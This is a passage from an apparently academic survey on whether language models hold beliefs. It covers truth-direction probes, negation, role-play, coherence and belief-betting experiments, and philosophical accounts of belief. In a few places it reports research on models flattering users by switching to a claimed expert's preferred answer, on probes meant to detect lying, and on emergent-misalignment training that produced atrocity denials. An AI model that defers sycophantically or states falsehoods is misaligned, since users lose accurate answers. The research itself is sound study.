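| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.45² + 0.45² = 0.405 | 0.55² + 0.55² = 0.605 |

The second pair is closer to the truth whether or not giraffes are mammals. Joyce proved that every incoherent set of degrees of belief has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are. Anyone who cares about accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid the first pair.

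One such pair could be a lapse of the kind people also have. If a probe did this with most statements, though, it would probably be detecting something a sentence shares with its negation, such as the association between giraffes and mammals. The model could still have coherent beliefs that the probe missed.

In an earlier paper, Levinstein and Herrmann found that real probes failed in roughly this way. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell had trained probes on statements without negations, such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "penguins can fly". On a set of common facts, adding negated statements reduced accuracy from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, and guessing would give about 50. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences. A method by Collin Burns and others, which looked for consistent answers instead of known truths, was also fragile.

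### What newer probes can do

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, argue that the fault lay in the models rather than the probes. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. Their score is the chance that a probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. The probes beat guessing on none of the topics with Llama 2 7B, four with the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and all six with the largest chat model, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct. Probes trained on a model with random weights did little better than guessing, so the probes weren't creating the distinction. The trend supports Bao and colleagues, although they counted any score above 0.5 as a success, which is a low standard for belief.

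The layer a probe reads also matters. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" labeled almost all true negated sentences as false and almost all false ones as true. In the middle layers, probes with the same training classified both affirmative and negated sentences well. A natural explanation is that the early layers represent whether the city and country match, and the model takes account of "not" later. A probe reading such an early layer could easily produce numbers like 0.9 and 0.8.

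Given these results, the old failure on negation seems less likely to hold for language models in general. The probes also probably don't rely only on the wording of the test sentences, since *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tried to predict truth from wording alone and did little better than chance on most of the usual datasets. But Poulis and colleagues found that probes trained on simple facts generalized much less well to statements that take several steps to check, such as "(37 + 15) − 4 = 48".

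The evidence on uniformity is mixed. Researchers typically train a probe to find a truth direction, a line through the space of a model's possible internal states along which true and false statements separate. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) tested three small models and found that probes trained on one task generally failed on others. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B on statements that were true by definition, by observation, by logic, in fiction or in ethics, and found that probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. It concludes that models have some truth directions that apply to many subjects and others that apply to few.

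The success with fiction complicates the claim that these probes detect belief. One of the "true" fictional statements was that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. If a probe trained on facts about the world also marks this sentence as true, it may be detecting what counts as the right thing to say on a subject. The probe would need to separate Frodo's journey from Neil Armstrong's, as readers do, before we could use it to learn what the model takes to be real.

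Ying and colleagues also tested whether the model uses the truth directions they had found, by pushing its activity along them. Pushing along a direction specific to one subject made the model more confident in correct answers. The most general direction was the best candidate for uniformity, but pushing along it made the model's answers slightly worse. They suggest that models may encode truth in general without relying on that encoding to answer questions.

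Their probes also did badly at detecting flattery. The researchers asked a model science and mathematics questions, then repeated them with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. When the model switched to the user's answer, they counted this as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths scored about 0.55, barely better than guessing. However, a model that defers to a user who claims a doctorate in mathematics may have changed its opinion, in which case it isn't lying. A probe trained on all the kinds of statement together did separate these cases, so something in the model differs when it gives in to the user, but that difference may not be insincerity.

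### Playing Darwin

Shanahan and others argued in 2023 that we should think of a language model as playing a role when it seems to express beliefs. A model playing Darwin will say that a substance called the aether carries light waves, and one playing a modern physicist will deny it. If a model only ever plays roles, neither statement expresses a belief of its own.

Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, looked for something inside a model that stays the same when its role changes. They had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters and used probes to read its internal response to false claims that the characters would have accepted. Prompting alone made the model identify as the character every time, but it had little effect on the probe scores for those claims.

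They also tried three kinds of training. The simplest used 300 questions answered in character, and the second trained the model more thoroughly in a character's outlook. The third produced emergent misalignment, the kind of spreading misbehaviour that Jose and Stastny tried to prevent. In the table, a shift of 1 would move a statement from the average rating of false statements to that of true ones.

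| Training | Shift towards "true" | Defends the claim when challenged | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Thorough character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row concerns different statements, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

The results for prompting count against the idea that a model is only its current role. Its internal states still distinguish the aether from real things while it talks like a Victorian. But Sturgeon and colleagues admit that the probes may be tracking how likely a statement is to appear in text, and modern texts seldom endorse the aether. The second row is also hard to interpret. The model usually defended the character's claims and reasoned from them, but the probes still placed those claims much closer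 to falsehoods than that behaviour would suggest. A dispositionalist would go by the behaviour, while someone who identifies belief with an internal tag would go by the probe if there were better evidence that the model used the information the probe detects.

### Truth as the standard for belief

Hofweber and colleagues grant that language models have states that represent the world, but they think such a state may not be a belief, even if it is accurate and the model uses it. They ask whether truth is the standard by which these states succeed or fail.

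A man can imagine that he is the head chef of a French restaurant without making a mistake, but if he falsely believes it, his belief is defective, even if it makes him more confident in the kitchen. Philosophers sum this up by saying that belief aims at truth. Bernard Williams discussed the idea in the 1970s, and David Velleman developed it, later with Nishi Shah. Shah and Velleman point out that someone deciding whether to believe that it is raining will ask whether it is raining, not whether the belief would be pleasant.

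Hofweber and colleagues argue that as long as a model is only learning to predict text, the standard for its internal states is how much they help with prediction. A model might predict its training text best by representing the world in a simple but false way. A false belief is defective, but this representation would be doing what it was supposed to do, so it wouldn't be a belief.

Hofweber and colleagues describe three ways for truth to become the standard for a model's internal states. Developers can train the model further with feedback that rewards truthful answers, as many do for chatbots. They can connect it to the world through something like a camera, or they can select the original training text for its truth. Text that merely happens to be true isn't enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for. Hofweber and colleagues admit that human raters can reward only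 what they think is true, so the link between feedback and truth may be too weak.

A point from Herrmann and Levinstein counts against the first half of this argument. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, yet it gave us minds that track the truth about many things, because this was useful. A model might likewise track truth because this helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could reply that tracking truth because it is useful for something else doesn't make truth the standard. But that reasoning would apply to human beliefs too. A false belief that a rustling bush hides a leopard may help someone survive, but it is still a mistake. If human beliefs can have truth as their own standard even though selection favoured them for something else, it isn't clear why the states of a model that has only learned to predict text couldn't as well.

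The kind of training also affects whether a model ought to be consistent. On the view of Hofweber and colleagues, standards of rationality don't apply to a model trained only on text, just as they don't apply to a toaster. Its training text is full of contradictions, and a model that reproduces them is doing what it was trained to do. People learn from the world, which contains no contradictions, so they ought not to believe any. The same holds for models trained to be truthful. Joyce's argument applies to them, so their degrees of belief in a statement and its negation ought to add up to 1.

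To say what a model's degrees of belief are, Hofweber and colleagues ask it whether something is the case and compare the probabilities of its possible replies:

> degree of belief = probability of assent / (probability of assent + probability of dissent)

A model's degree of belief in a claim can be defined as the probability that it affirms the claim when asked, divided by the probability that it either affirms or denies it. Suppose a model asked whether giraffes are mammals gives a probability of 0.6 to "yes" and similar replies, 0.2 to "no" and similar replies, and 0.2 to evasions. Its degree of belief is then 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75. This definition allows incoherent beliefs, because the model could also be likely to say "yes" when asked whether giraffes are not mammals. The definition doesn't work for a model that lies. If a model contradicts itself, we can't easily tell whether it has failed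 to meet the standard of truth or has accurately learned inconsistent text.

### How coherent are the answers?

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, tested language models for coherence with questions from the Leap-of-Thought dataset. A typical set of questions is whether birds have wings, whether a blackbird is a bird, and whether blackbirds have wings. A model that answers "yes" to the first two is coherent if it also answers "yes" to the third. Larger models were only somewhat more coherent, and the best result came from Claude Instant 1.2, a small model by the standards of the time.

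The coherence test is easier to pass than it seems. A model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect score for coherence, though it would be less accurate. A model could also pass by learning separately that blackbirds are birds and that blackbirds have wings, without connecting the two facts. Block's imaginary machine, which only looks up stored replies, would pass for much the same reason.

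Results from 2026 depend a lot on the method. *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints* (2026) used the probabilities that models assign to words and found that models often failed to treat a statement and its negation consistently. In all three model families it tested, larger models often did worse on some kinds of inference. By contrast, *Not What You Meant* (2026) gave models explicit rules for interpreting "not", and Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol applied them without error. This shows that the models can reason with negation, but not that their own opinions are consistent.

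*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides the best recent evidence for coherence. The researchers gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields. In one field, a model read the transcript of a game and judged whether a certain player was secretly the werewolf. The other two fields were kidney disease and the results of social science experiments. For each case, the researchers asked for 16 responses, including a probability, a decision and several bets. They then tested whether a single number, treated as the model's degree of belief, could predict responses they had held back.

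For example, suppose the number for "this player is the werewolf" is 0.25, and the model is offered a bet that wins two points if he is and loses one if he isn't. The average result is 0.25 × 2 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.25 points, so the model should refuse. If the bet wins four points instead, the average is +0.25, and it should accept. It should also choose the same way when the researchers describe the same decision in terms of the consequences of a mistake.

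The most capable models came close to this. In comparisons between pairs of cases, the single number usually put the held-back responses in the right order, scoring 0.8 to 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5. Weaker models were less predictable and often accepted only better odds when the decision was called a bet. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest model tested for this effect, hardly showed it. For the best models, a directly requested probability did over 90 per cent as well as all the other responses combined.

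These results make it hard to argue that current models answer too erratically for talk of belief to be useful. But the models were mostly forming judgments about a transcript or a patient they had just read about. The study shows that such judgments can guide many different answers, but it gives little evidence about facts a model has stored in its weights. Smolin and Wilder also didn't examine the models' internal states, and they accept that a sceptic could agree with all their findings and still deny that models believe anything.

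They also had two models reason about a case several times before giving a probability. About half of the variation in the probabilities depended on which piece of reasoning came first. So a model's weights alone may not determine what it believes about a case. The believer might be the model together with a particular conversation, or perhaps a character it is playing, and philosophers disagree about which. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that a change of context alters models' beliefs far more easily than those of people or animals. This makes it harder to say that a model has a standing belief, like that of the woman who still believes giraffes are mammals while she sleeps.

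### Where philosophers stand

Several philosophers argue that language models have beliefs or could easily have them. In a 2024 paper, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued that models have internal representations by the standards of the main theories of representation, but they left open whether models have stable dispositions to act. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) argues that language agents, which are programs that use a language model to pursue goals, can have beliefs and desires on nearly all of the theories it considers. On Robert Stalnaker's theory, for example, to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true. An agent that books a taxi to 53rd Street to reach the museum seems to meet this condition, if its goals count as desires.

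Chalmers (2025) is more cautious. He hopes researchers will learn to read a model's attitudes from its internals, including what it treats as true and what it is trying to bring about. He also uses the term "quasi-belief" for a state that lets us interpret a system as believing something, whether or not it really does. This is a sensible way to describe the experiments without first settling what belief is, but it leaves open what a quasi-belief would need to become a belief.

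Schwitzgebel has a similar term, "belief*", for what a model has if it shows the behaviour and reasoning typical of a belief but not the experiences. According to Ward and colleagues, a model meets the behavioural part of his criterion if it consistently gives the same or a similar answer when asked directly. Mrs. T met that condition to the end, so testing whether a model draws conclusions matters more than testing whether it repeats itself.

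Others take the opposite extreme and think that a model only predicts text. Herrmann and Levinstein are right that this doesn't follow from how developers train it, but their reply shows only that models could have beliefs. The table gives the verdict each account supports on the present evidence.

| Account | Verdict on current models | Finding that would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Inner sentences | Undecided, since probes detect differences between true and false statements but don't show that anything works as a premise | The same internal state for a fact taking part in many unrelated inferences |
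| Functionalism | Favourable for models that infer, answer and act on the results | Evidence that the apparent inferences are mostly memorized answers |
| Holism | Favourable where a model's answers on a subject fit together | Frequent contradictions on that subject in the most capable models |
| Interpretationism | Favourable for the most capable models in the tasks tested | Failure of the same beliefs to predict what models do in longer tasks |
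| Schwitzgebel's dispositionalism | Belief* in many cases, but doubtful as full belief | Good evidence about whether models have conscious experience |
| Herrmann and Levinstein's requirements | Not yet met together | A general truth representation that changes answers on many subjects when researchers alter it |
| Truth as the standard for belief | No for models trained only to predict text, and perhaps for those trained to be truthful | Evidence that the later training rewarded pleasing answers rather than true ones |
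| Role-play | The beliefs belong to the characters, if to anything | An internal state that stays the same across characters and guides what each of them does |
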